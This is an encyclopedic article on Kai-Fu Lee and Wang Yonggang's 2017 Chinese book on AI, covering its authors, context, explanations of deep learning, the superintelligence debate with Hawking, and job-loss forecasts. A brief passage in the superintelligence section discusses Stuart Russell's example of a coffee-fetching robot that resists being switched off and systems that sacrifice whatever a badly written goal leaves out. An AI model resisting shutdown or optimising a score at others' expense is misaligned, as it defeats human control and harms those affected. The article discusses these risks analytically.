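# "Artificial Intelligence" (2017), the Chinese popular book by Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Yonggang

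## The authors, the publication and the readers in China

《人工智能》 ("Artificial Intelligence") is a Chinese book about artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work normally requiring human intelligence, such as translating a text or reading a medical scan. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who became a venture capitalist, wrote it for general readers with Wang Yonggang, a software engineer. Cultural Development Press in Beijing published it in May 2017. Lee and Wang list tasks at which AI already outperforms people, discuss the human abilities they think it cannot match, and forecast how it will affect jobs. The book came out a year after a computer program defeated one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and two months before the Chinese government issued a national plan for AI. Outside China, Lee is better known for *AI Superpowers*, his 2018 book on AI in China and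 the United States.

### Lee and Wang

Lee received his doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. His dissertation described Sphinx, a speech recognition system with a large vocabulary. It could recognize speech without pauses between words, from speakers whose voices were not in its training data. Sphinx learned the statistics of speech sounds from recordings, whereas older systems had relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. With Sanjoy Mahajan, Lee also built Bill, a program for the board game Othello that won the US tournament for computer players in 1989. Lee (2026) recalled in *靠什么赢在AI时代* ("What Wins in the AI Age"), an article for the newspaper People's Daily, that he had called AI the last step in humanity's effort to know and understand itself in his application letter to Carnegie Mellon. He added that he now believes this more firmly.

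Kai-Fu Lee joined Apple in 1990, where he led research and development groups, and later managed divisions at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. In 1998 he moved to Microsoft and set up its research laboratory in Beijing, now Microsoft Research Asia. From 2005 to 2009 he ran Google's business in China. He then founded the investment firm that became Sinovation Ventures (创新工场).

In *Shaping a smart world*, a China Daily article on the book, Xing (2017) credits Lee with three decades of AI research. This is generous, because Lee did and managed research only until about 2000 and was mainly an executive and investor afterwards. His own technical work also came well before the rise of deep learning, in which many-layered networks are trained on large amounts of data. Deep learning produced most of the advances that made AI a popular subject in the 2010s.

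Wang's engineering experience was more recent. Sinovation Ventures' profile *王咏刚* describes him as a Peking University graduate who spent more than ten years at Google as an engineer and senior technical manager. He worked on desktop search, product search and the Google Pinyin input method, which lets people type Chinese characters by spelling out their sounds. He also worked on the knowledge graph, Google's database of facts and the links between them, and the animated drawings on its home page. At Sinovation he became executive dean of the AI institute, which Lee had founded in autumn 2016 to turn AI research into products and train engineers.

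Library catalogs list the two men as joint authors, and Xing attributes the forecasts to both of them. The subtitle, which translates roughly as "Kai-Fu Lee on how AI will reshape the future of individuals, business and society," names only Lee, evidently because the publisher was using his name to sell the book. The subtitle does not show who wrote which chapter, so the claims in the book are best treated as joint ones.

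### The book as published

A public library in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, lists Lee and Wang (2017), *Ren gong zhi neng* (the title in Latin letters), as having 295 pages, color illustrations and the ISBN 9787514217155. Some lists of Lee's works name a different publisher, Beijing Xiron Books. Xiron is a private company, and in China such companies commonly plan and market books for which a state-owned press supplies the ISBN. Such an arrangement would explain the two names.

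The Goodreads blurb for *人工智能* (2017) begins with the statement that AI has already arrived and is almost everywhere. It mentions self-driving cars and early attempts at machine translation, writing and painting. The rest is mostly questions to the reader about whether we really know what AI is, whether we are ready to develop alongside it, how we should think about the proper places of people and machines, and how we should plan for the years ahead. The publisher was offering guidance to people who had heard a lot about AI in a short time and did not know what to make of it.

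### AlphaGo and the national plan

Most of what they had heard concerned Go. The game is about 2,500 years old, and its rules fit into nine sentences, but it allows more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe. According to a summary of *AI Superpowers* by UNAM, Mexico's national university, many players believed that no machine could win at Go because machines have no intuition. Engineers doubted that a computer could evaluate so many possibilities efficiently. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

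In China the result caused alarm as well as excitement. Liu (2016), *人工智能时代来临，拥抱还是拒绝？* ("The Age of AI Is Coming: Embrace It or Refuse It?"), described both reactions in Science and Technology Review, a Chinese journal where he was an editor. He recalled the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning that full AI could lead to human extinction. Liu was reviewing the Chinese translation of a popular book by the American computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, and he argued for popular books on AI in general. He wrote that people who knew AI only from science fiction would have no way to respond to the real changes in their life and work. In the spring of 2016, Chinese readers could turn to a translated American guide. A year later they had several by well-known Chinese authors, including Lee and Wang's book and Yang (2017), *Ren gong zhi neng zhen de lai le* ("Artificial Intelligence Is Really Coming"),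 by the television host Yang Lan, from a publisher in Nanjing.

AlphaGo returned in the last week of May 2017 and beat Ke Jie, China's best player, by three games to none. Lee and Wang's book was already in print, so the match can't have influenced it, though it probably helped sales. Lee immediately used the match as an example. "When AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, it felt no joy," he said in remarks published in the University of Hong Kong's *Autumn Issue, 2017* (2017). He later called the match China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers*.

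The argument over whether AI threatened people also continued. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017) ("Will AI Threaten Humanity? Opinion Is Polarized"), another article in Science and Technology Review, was prompted by a piece that Lee had published in The New York Times in late June. Earlier warnings had mostly been about machines taking people's work, but Lee thought the greatest danger was what AI would do to the balance of the world economy and of power between countries. The Science and Technology Review article also mentions AI that Chinese readers could already see for themselves, such as news-writing programs at Tencent and the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, and Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice, whose conversation could pass for a person's.

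China's cabinet, the State Council (2017), then set out three stages of AI development in *新一代人工智能发展规划* ("New Generation AI Development Plan"), which it signed on July 8 and released on July 20. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI technology and its use. By 2025 it was to lead the world in some areas, and by 2030 it was to be ahead overall and serve as a main global center of AI innovation. The target for the core AI industry rose from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 400 billion in 2025 and more than 1 trillion in 2030. The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results, was well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far fewer top specialists than it needed.

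In the plan, the State Council called for popular writing about AI, encouraged scientists to take part in it, and ordered AI courses for primary and secondary schools. It also told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and to retrain people who did simple, repetitive work or lost their jobs to AI. Lee and Wang's book suited this policy well, though they had published it before the plan and did not write it in response. The State Council named no titles, and the plan is not evidence that any school or official reading list adopted the book.

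### The competing book from Baidu

A month before Lee and Wang's book appeared, Li Yanhong (Robin Li) published *Intelligence Revolution*. Li founded Baidu, which runs China's main search engine and was one of the first companies in the country to invest heavily in AI research. Xing covered both books in an article for China Daily and found that Li described a similar picture in more detail. She also wrote that his book was "crammed with technological terms, company products" and Baidu's vision of AI, and was useful to people who wanted to know where the company was heading. Judging by the publisher's description, the English edition, *Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, seems much the same. The description presents Baidu's scientists and managers as pioneers and promises material on computing power, big data, deep learning and intelligent manufacturing.

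Li also had a political purpose. He urged the government to support deeper and wider AI research at the national level. In March 2017 he proposed using AI and large data sets against child trafficking and traffic jams to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top advisory body, of which he was a member. In July the State Council adopted a national program of the general kind he wanted. Xing's article appeared two weeks before its release, so it draws no connection.

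Li had recruited Liu Cixin, China's most famous science fiction writer, to write the preface. Liu thought society might adapt too slowly to AI and suffer waves of unemployment and endless conflict, or it might manage the transition, which would then be the biggest change ever in the way people live. Lee and Wang were calmer. Xing quotes them as expecting that unemployment from AI "won't be as serious as many have been worried." The two books must have competed for many of the same buyers, but Li's served readers interested in Baidu or policy, while Lee and Wang wrote more for individuals who wondered what would become of their own work.

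### Readers

No reliable sales figure for the 2017 book is available, but the size of Lee's existing audience is documented. *李开复(Kai-fu Lee)*, a biography on the Chinese financial news site Caixin, credits him with more than 50 million followers on social media and ten bestselling books in Chinese. The World Economic Forum's *李开复* lists five bestsellers in China and adds that he has given speeches to half a million students there. Both texts read like publicity, and neither singles out the 2017 book. Still, few other authors on AI could reach so many young Chinese readers directly, and this probably helped the book more than any review did.

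By March 2026 the book had 41 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of about 3.8 out of five. Ten readers gave it five stars, 16 gave four, twelve gave three, three gave two and none gave one. In the only written review, from May 25, 2017, the reviewer wondered whether an AI from the future had written "this excellent book." Goodreads has little following in mainland China, and the book's blurb on the site ends with an advertisement from a shop that ships Chinese books abroad. The ratings therefore probably come largely from Chinese readers overseas, who liked the book well enough. There are too few ratings to draw strong conclusions, and they don't show how readers in mainland China received the book.

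### The authors' commercial interest

Both authors stood to gain if people believed that AI was important and close at hand. Lee's venture capital firm, Sinovation, bought shares in young companies and profited when their value rose, so it benefited when founders, engineers and customers moved into the fields where it invested. Caixin later reported that Sinovation had backed more than 400 companies and managed about 20 billion yuan. Wang became a co-founder of AInnovation (创新奇智), which sells AI to businesses.

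Lee's public appearances that spring show how closely the book matched his work as an investor. On April 27 he spoke at a technology conference in Beijing about scientists who start AI companies. Sinovation Ventures reported that he was very confident about such companies and expected AI to spread in three stages: first through data that businesses already hold online, then through cameras and other sensors, and finally through full automation, with driverless cars as the main example. In May, the month of publication, he gave the commencement speech at Columbia University's engineering school. *李开复哥大毕业演讲* (2017) reports that he urged the graduates to pursue careers in AI. According to Xing, he also predicted that AI would upend every financial company within ten years. She writes that Lee considered self-driving cars, finance, machine translation and computer-aided diagnosis the most promising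 fields, and a venture investor could put money into any of them.

His advice did not always favor more start-ups. At the Beijing conference he asked scientists not to join or found companies just for the money, and he called top researchers a scarce resource. He preferred that they stay at their universities and license their inventions or release them as open source. Investors also benefit from that arrangement, since somebody has to build a business on the licensed invention, but he was not urging researchers to leave their laboratories.

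Lee was open about his position at Sinovation. The report of the Columbia speech introduces him as the firm's founder and chief executive and the head of its AI institute. But Xing's article describes him as a former executive of Google and Microsoft and Wang as a former Google engineer, and doesn't mention Sinovation, where both then worked. People who learned of the book from China Daily would have thought Lee and Wang were technologists with no commercial interest in the subject. Li's book hardly had this problem, because it mentioned Baidu and its products throughout.

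This is a reason for care with Lee and Wang's claims about how fast AI will spread and how much money it will make, though it doesn't make them false. It matters less for their explanations of how the technology works. Lee's stake has since grown. In 2023 he founded 01.AI, which develops AI models and sells AI tools to companies. In August 2026, when Beijing Daily (2026) covered the launch of his latest book in *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?*, he was 01.AI's chief executive and Sinovation's chairman. In his People's Daily article that month, Lee told companies to rebuild their operations around AI, and estimated that within three to five years faster rivals might challenge those that had not reformed substantially.

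## How the book explains AI, and whether machines will surpass people

In its blurb for Lee and Wang's book, the publisher asks readers whether they really know what AI is. Lee answered that question in speeches and articles in 2017 and 2018, some within weeks of the book's release. These are credited to Lee alone, so they are good evidence of his views but only indirect evidence of the book's contents.

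### What counts as AI

Experts have never agreed on a definition of AI. According to AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 report from a long-running Stanford University study, the lack of one has probably helped the field grow. AI100 uses the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition, in which AI is the work of making machines intelligent, and intelligence is the quality that lets a thing "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment." Deng Zhidong (2016), a computer science professor at Tsinghua University, gave a more technical definition in *"弱人工智能+"时代来了* ("The Age of 'Weak AI+' Has Arrived"), an interview with Science and Technology Review. He described AI as the design of systems that perceive their surroundings and act to maximize their chance of success. Neither definition requires a machine to think the way people do or to feel anything.

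Lee reached a similar view, though when he applied to graduate school in 1983 he expected AI to reveal how the brain works. In *人工智能的未来* ("The Future of AI"), a lecture that a Tencent website published in February 2018, he called that hope "a little naive" and said that AI today has nothing to do with copying the brain. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, his speech at the University of Hong Kong, Lee (2017) called AI "a new generation engine based on big data and logic." In 2026 he stood by his 1983 application letter, so he seems to have changed his mind again.

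In the Tencent lecture, Lee described the history of AI as two disappointments and a third attempt. Researchers in the 1950s promised to work out how the brain functions and to solve the problem within ten years. They failed, and the funding stopped. Excitement returned around the time Lee finished his doctorate, when many people expected neural networks (layers of simple computing units that learn from examples) to succeed where expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, had not. Neural networks disappointed people too. Expectations were higher than ever in the third round, which succeeded using neural networks with far more data and computing power. By 2017 Lee could name Chinese companies that used the technology every day, including the ride-hailing service Didi and the delivery company Meituan.

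### How deep learning works

Lee told a Beijing audience in April 2017 that deep learning was like a "super Excel" spreadsheet. According to the Sinovation Ventures transcript, he said that you put in a lot of data, then one more item, and get back a prediction, a judgment or a classification. The program learns who is who from enough faces, the next move from enough Go games, and what a customer will want from enough shopping records. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Newsletter No. 536* reports a simpler example from a later lecture, in which a network that receives many pictures of food learns to sort them into "hot dog" and "not hot dog."

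The training pictures need labels. In an example from *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2021), people supply many thousands of images marked "Dog" and a huge number marked "No Dog," and the trained system can then classify new photographs. Engineers call this supervised learning.

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that record the color and brightness of each dot. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last unit produces a number between 0 and 1, the network's estimate of the probability that the picture shows a hot dog. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are no better than guesses.

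Suppose that the last unit has only two inputs. One is 0.8, from a unit that responds to long reddish shapes, and the other is 0.2, from a unit that responds to round edges. The weights are 0.5 and −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, and a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), turns it into an estimate of 0.57. The label on the picture is "hot dog," which counts as 1, so the estimate is 0.43 too low. The training program now changes each weight according to a simple rule:

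new weight = old weight + step size × (label − estimate) × input

With a step size of 1, the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.84 and the second from −0.5 to −0.41. For the same picture, the unit now gives 0.64, closer to the right answer. The first weight changed more because its input was larger and so had more influence on the estimate.

A real network has many layers and millions of weights or more. To correct the earlier layers, the program uses backpropagation, which works backward from the final error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The program goes through the whole collection of pictures many times, adjusting the weights in much smaller steps than in this example so that one picture does not undo what the network learned from the others. Units that detect sausages or buns develop because they reduce the error, without an engineer programming the network to look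 for either.

Lee's spreadsheet comparison gives the right idea of a neural network's inputs and outputs, but it is misleading about how the network gets from one to the other. In a spreadsheet, a person writes the formulas and anyone can read them. A network's formula comes from training and is spread over all its weights, and even its designers have trouble explaining why it gave a particular answer.

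The comparison also makes AI sound more dependent on human records than it was. A July 2017 article on the AI debate in Science and Technology Review quoted Deng as saying that AlphaGo combined supervised learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and strengthens those that lead to wins. AlphaGo had played a large share of its games against itself. Five months after Lee and Wang's book appeared, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. A program can make its own training data in this way when a computer can check the results by rule, as it can in Go.

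Lee was more explicit about AI's weaknesses in an online talk during the Covid-19 pandemic. Schwarzman College, a graduate school at Tsinghua, reported that he listed its dependence on data, its difficulty with problems that cross fields, and the cost of computing.

### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Chinese writers on AI commonly divide it into three levels. Narrow AI (弱人工智能, literally "weak AI") does one task or several similar ones. General AI (强人工智能, "strong AI") could do any task a person can. Superintelligence (超人工智能) would outperform human experts in every field. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Clinical Pathology*, a 2025 review, uses the same scale, so it has become fairly standard.

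A narrow system can be far better than any person at its own task. In his April speech, Lee mentioned Megvii, a Sinovation portfolio company that had gathered 50 billion face images and could recognize any of 3 million people at any moment. He called this ability superhuman, but it was the system's only one, and he told the same audience that AI understands just one field at a time.

"Strong AI" has a second meaning that causes much confusion. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence in Current Diabetes Management and Prediction*, describes strong AI as versatile and as having something close to human consciousness. Its examples are Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films, and the robot cat Doraemon. But versatility and consciousness are separate properties, since a machine might do every job a person can do without experiencing anything.

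Two years before the book, many Chinese readers encountered the idea of superintelligence in an American blogger's essay, which spread widely in Chinese translation on the messaging app WeChat. William Wang (2015), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the essay in *奇点理论：是关于人工智能的科学理论？还是垃圾科学？* ("Singularity Theory: A Scientific Theory of AI, or Junk Science?"). The blogger compared the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival of an all-powerful god on Earth and asked whether the god would be kind. Wang complained that the essay's hand-drawn charts had no real data behind them. He traced the "singularity," the moment when machines overtake people and upend society, to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within 30 years. Deng also told Science and Technology Review that general AI was still a very long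 way off, and that even AlphaGo's win was progress only in narrow AI.

### The warnings and Lee's reply

Stephen Hawking spoke by video at the same Beijing conference as Lee in April 2017. Hawking argued that a computer can in theory do anything a biological brain can do, so computers could equal human intelligence and then exceed it. An AI at that level would redesign itself faster and faster, and people could not keep up because biological evolution is slow. It might develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. He said the existing means of controlling AI were inadequate and asked for research into better ones. He did not say disaster was likely, and he called himself an optimist. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, was blunter in July, when he told a meeting of American governors that AI was the greatest threat facing human civilization and asked for quick government action.

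Lee spoke after Hawking and was cautious at first. He told the conference that the future Hawking had described was real. He said it was unknown whether AI would become conscious, control people or improve itself.

By the summer Lee was far more definite. Facebook had run an experiment in which two chatbots talked to each other and drifted out of normal English, and news outlets ran headlines saying that AI had invented its own language. The Chinese version of Lee's essay for the American news site Quartz, published by Sinovation Ventures, opened with this story and his earlier comments on fears about AI. He had said that AI was only a tool, and that talk of superintelligence and human extinction had no real engineering basis. He based this on 37 years of AI research, development and investment, which must include some of his undergraduate years. He also thought that too much worry would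 make the public overlook both the opportunities and the more urgent problems. Lee (2017) had written in his New York Times article, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, that any singularity was possibly "hundreds of years, if ever," away.

The book's argument depends on the claims that nobody knows how to build general AI, that machines have no desires, and that people can only worry about so much at once.

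Most researchers in 2017 would have accepted that nobody knew how to build general AI, but it is much harder to infer from this when it will be built. The history Lee told in his own lecture is a reason not to try, since the neural networks that disappointed everyone around 1990 turned out to need mainly more data and faster computers. An engineer in 1995 might have said that no known method could recognize faces reliably, even though the right method already existed. Lee later told a Shanghai conference that deep learning had matured and that universities needed to invent something better to replace it, but that there was no way to predict a scientific invention (Sinovation Ventures, 2019). If so, he had no grounds for ruling out such an invention for decades.

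Lee and Hawking disagreed less than their tone suggests. According to an Asia Society article on optimism about AI, Hawking predicted in 2015 that machines would become more capable than people within a century. Lee thought it might take several centuries. Even if Lee's estimate was right, Hawking could reply that nobody knew how long it would take to learn to control such a machine either, and that it would be better to finish that work first.

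Lee's favorite claim was the one about desires. In his Hong Kong speech, he said that AlphaGo had no wish to stay alive and was gone when Google shut it down. He was right about AlphaGo. His point also answers Hawking's phrase about a machine with a will of its own, and people who get their ideas about AI from films probably need to hear it.

A machine can be dangerous without having a will of its own. Lee wrote in the Quartz essay that AI is good at optimizing work with a clear goal. A person has to write that goal down, usually as a score, and the machine will sacrifice anything the score leaves out if doing so raises the score. Facebook's chatbots are a harmless example. A researcher there explained that the bots were not rewarded for keeping to English grammar, so they dropped it, and not to hide what they were saying. A more capable system with a badly written goal and control over money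 or machinery could do serious damage in the same way.

Such a system could resist being switched off even without fearing death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody turns it off, so it has to stay on to achieve its goal. Lee could have answered that this robot must understand what an off switch does and plan around it, and that no machine of 2017 could. This is a fair answer, but it relies on a lack of ability rather than a lack of desires, so it would no longer hold once machines can plan.

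Lee followed his own advice about where to direct attention when he questioned Hawking at the Beijing conference. He asked about the large internet companies, which he said were violating users' privacy and shutting small companies out of the data they needed. Lee said that Hawking often spoke of restraining AI, but "it's much harder to restrain humans." The question was a good one, though Lee had a financial interest in it as an investor in small companies. Hawking thought that the companies used the data only for statistics, but that any use of personal information should be banned.

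Lee offered no evidence that fear of extinction draws attention away from such problems, and Hawking's speech is slight evidence that it doesn't have to. Hawking discussed the choices self-driving cars must make in an emergency, autonomous weapons, surveillance and job losses before he came to superintelligence. Lee had a better case against newspapers, which gave a great deal of space that summer to two chatbots that wrote ungrammatical sentences.

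### The 2017 prediction in late 2026

Most of Lee's Quartz essay is about robots. He thought it absurd to expect humanoid robots in ordinary homes soon, because mechanical control was improving more slowly than software, and sensors were still expensive, bulky and power-hungry. He expected better speech recognition and translation, and conversation within limited subjects. He also predicted that for decades to come robots would be unable to reason with common sense, create or plan independently, and would have no self-awareness, emotions or human desires. He thought known techniques could not produce an all-knowing, all-capable AI, and that such an AI might never exist. In his view, people create, while AI only optimizes what has already been created.

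A mathematical proof overturned part of this nine years later. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

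The proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts the prediction about creativity. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years, so there was no existing one to optimize. The prediction about planning has also failed, at least if planning means organizing a very long argument toward a fixed end. Only the word "independently" still holds, because Bernhard Riemann set the problem and Levent Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is not an example of a machine picking its own problems for its own reasons, which would be a further step.

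The proof is also a poor test of common sense, because mathematics has explicit rules and a checker that accepts or rejects each line, much as a game of Go has a winner. Everyday judgment has neither. A better test is Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI* (2026), an introduction to AI for people who can't program, because writing such a book requires guessing what beginners know and what will confuse them. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its fourteen chapters and drew the diagrams on September 2, the day the model was released to the public, and a professor, Zhu Yanmin, reviewed and approved the text. Together, the proof and the primer also contradict Lee's remark that AI understands only one field.

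Lee's statement about known techniques has proved the least accurate. In June 2017, weeks before the essay, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. These models still learn by guessing, measuring the error and adjusting the weights. Lee was wrong about how far the methods of his day could go, though this doesn't settle whether these models will lead to an AI that can do everything a person can.

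Others have been too optimistic or too pessimistic about the same question. Dörfler (2021), in *What AI Still Can't Do*, recalled that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that AI would prove an important theorem within ten years, and judged this still "nowhere near" happening. AI did prove one five years after Dörfler wrote, about six decades later than Simon had predicted.

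The proof is evidence of what Claude can do, but it would look the same whether or not Claude felt anything while producing it. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes Lee's other claims, about self-awareness, emotion and desire. It also has no bearing on his doubts about household robots, which were about motors and sensors.

Lee has since changed his view of what separates people from machines. Lee (2018) said in *We Are Here To Create* that creation is one very valid reason for human existence. In August 2026 he told reporters that AI would have the advantage in every field that involves data. Beijing Daily listed three human strengths from his remarks: intuition, emotional connection and dealing with other people.

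## What the book forecasts for jobs

According to Xing, Lee and Wang expected AI to replace about half of the jobs that people held in 2017, those that need "less than five seconds of thinking," in the near future. They still told readers not to worry too much about unemployment: "Simple jobs will be replaced, and new jobs will be created." Xing also reports Lee as saying that AI would inevitably put more people out of work.

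Lee and Wang also wrote that "at least half of the people should find their new positions" working with machines, which is less comforting than they probably intended. Suppose 50 of every 100 workers lose their jobs. If "the people" are those 50, as many as 25 may not find new work, which is about the US unemployment rate at the worst point of the Great Depression. If "the people" are all 100 workers, the phrase may only mean that half of them will work alongside machines, and it leaves open what happens to the rest. Lee and Wang may well have expected more than the minimum of half, but unemployment stays mild only if the true figure is far above it.

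The book has a chapter on what Lee and Wang thought AI could not achieve. Xing lists reasoning and abstraction across fields, imagination, aesthetic judgment, human emotions and self-consciousness. Presumably the new jobs would draw on these.

### The five-second rule

The phrase about five seconds comes from the five-second rule (五秒鐘準則), which holds that AI is likely to replace a job if a person can make the decisions it requires within five seconds. *淺析 AI 人工智慧對職業的影響* ("A Brief Analysis of AI's Effect on Occupations"), an essay by three students at a girls' high school in Taiwan, credits the rule to the book's Taiwan edition. A school essay is a modest source, but its account agrees with Xing's. Lee also used the test in a live interview with Quartz in May 2017, which Gershgorn reported in *Why your Arts degree could give you an advantage*.

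Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, had published a similar rule in Harvard Business Review in November 2016. His limit was one second and applied to a single mental task, while Lee and Wang made the much bolder claim that their rule applied to whole jobs.

The rule made sense given the technology of 2017. A decision that takes a few seconds usually involves recognizing something, such as a face, a faulty part or a familiar request. Neural networks were already good at recognition, and people make such decisions so often that a company can collect many thousands of examples for training.

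A security guard who watches camera screens makes one quick decision after another, such as whether a person is on the staff list or a door has been open too long. The book's rule therefore puts the job at high risk. The rule was right about watching screens even in 2017, when Megvii's software could pick a face out of 3 million. But it counts only the decisions and leaves out the physical work that follows them, such as walking around the building, calming angry visitors and getting people out during a fire.

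The rule errs in the other direction for loan officers. Lee said in his Columbia speech that a human loan officer takes days to approve a loan, so by the rule the job should be safe. But in the same speech he described a Chinese company in his portfolio that approved loans in seconds, had far fewer defaults than a human officer and would make almost 30 million loans that year. He didn't say whether the company and the officer dealt with similar borrowers, so the comparison of defaults is weak, but the speed alone is enough to contradict the rule. A lender has records of past borrowers and whether they repaid, and a network can learn from those records however long a person would need to read them. Lee seems to have understood this, because in the Quartz interview he expected receptionists and factory workers to lose their jobs first, followed by people who make decisions from numbers, such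 as bankers, traders and insurance adjusters.

Almost all office work, including the loan officer's, consists of many small judgments that each take only seconds. A defender of the rule could apply it to each of those judgments, but it would then mark nearly every job as exposed.

A freelance designer's work shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ten hours spent on a brochure could include 7,200 five-second decisions about details such as typefaces, spacing and colors. Those decisions depend on one another and on what the client wants, so in 2017 nobody could have handed the whole project to a machine. The designer's job would have counted as safe under both the rule and the book's chapter on imagination and beauty.

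*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, on real paid freelance projects. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and that its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

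Over a long project, a small gain in reliability makes a large difference, which helps to explain how the score could rise so fast. Suppose that a project depends on 200 decisions and that one bad decision spoils it. If the agent gets each decision right with probability p, it completes the project with probability p^200. A success rate of 2.5% then requires a p of about 98.2%, and a rate of 41.3% requires about 99.6%, so the agent only had to cut its errors from about 18 per thousand decisions to about 4. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the true numbers are different. Lee and Wang's rule doesn't account for this effect, because it is based on how long a person thinks about one decision and not on how many decisions a machine can get right in a row.

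Claude still fails on more than half of the projects. The index also covers only work that a freelancer can deliver remotely, and it doesn't measure how many clients have stopped hiring designers.

### Half of all jobs by 2027

Lee's public forecasts that spring were more dramatic than the book's reassuring tone suggests. On May 15 he told Columbia's engineering graduates that AI would replace half of human jobs within ten years, according to the transcript in *李开复哥大毕业演讲*, a report by the Chinese news service Sina Tech. It would replace traders, bankers, accountants and research analysts, most factory workers and assistants, and many reporters, doctors and teachers. He said an investment algorithm had earned him eight times as much as his private banker the year before. He predicted an "Age of Plenty," with progress against poverty and more free time, but said it would also be an "Age of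 Confusion," in which many people would become depressed because they had lost their jobs and the sense of purpose that came with them. He also told CNBC in 2017 that AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs" and wipe out poverty, according to Ma (2024) in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*.

Lee described the figure to the graduates as an engineer's extrapolation from known algorithms and the real workforce. According to Gershgorn, he was extrapolating from a 2013 Oxford study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation over perhaps a decade or two. They were estimating what machines might become able to do, not how many jobs employers would automate. Lee rounded the number up, chose the short end of the period and spoke of human jobs in general rather than US jobs.

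Lee's forecast and the book's calm one can both be true if people who lose their jobs soon find others. Losing half of all jobs over ten years means that about 5 of every 100 workers lose a job to AI each year. At any time, 2 or 3 in every 100 would be out of work for this reason if each needed six months to find another job, and 15 if each needed three years. The outcome depends heavily on how quickly people can retrain. Lee gave a reason to worry about that when he said that AI would change the world faster than the Industrial Revolution had.

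At Columbia, Lee said he expected the new jobs to come from caring for people. Patients would want a "doctor of love" to listen to and encourage them even if a machine made better diagnoses, and such doctors would outnumber today's. Other displaced workers could become tour guides, concierges, bartenders or sushi chefs. Lee said this would solve the employment problem, but he did not estimate how many such workers customers would pay for. Gershgorn reports that where there was no pay, Lee suggested volunteering with support from some kind of basic income. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for paid work, so these volunteers would not appear in the unemployment rate, and the book's mild forecast could come true even if paid work became scarce.

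In January 2019 Lee extended his forecast, saying that half of all jobs would go within 15 years, or by about 2034, according to China Daily's *李开复:15年内,全球半数工作将被人工智能取代* (2019) ("Kai-Fu Lee: AI Will Replace Half of the World's Jobs Within 15 Years"). In March 2024 he returned to the earlier date, calling the 2027 forecast "uncannily accurate" when Fortune's editor asked whether it still held. Ma quotes him as saying that he had been a little nervous about it until generative AI convinced everybody that he was right about the pace. This is evidence about people's opinions, and he gave no figures for jobs lost.

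On December 2, 2026, Lee told a Fortune conference in Macau that 40% would now be "a very conservative estimate" of the share of jobs AI will take, because language models and agents had developed faster than he predicted. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) compares this with a 2019 prediction of about 40% within 15 years. Lee didn't give a new number or date.

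### Employment in 2026

Lee has not always been clear about whether he means jobs or parts of jobs. At Columbia he spoke of jobs, but in March 2018 he said that if AI took over half of "our job tasks," people would have more time to think about why they exist.

Automating half of a job's tasks does not necessarily displace half of the workers who do it. For example, a bank might have 100 clerks who spend half their time checking forms. If software takes over the checking and the bank has no more business than before, it needs only 50 clerks and displaces the other 50. If lower costs double its business, it needs all 100 and displaces nobody. Clerks who do lose their jobs add to unemployment only while they are looking for other work.

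The Remote Labor Index is about tasks, while the best evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used ADP payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

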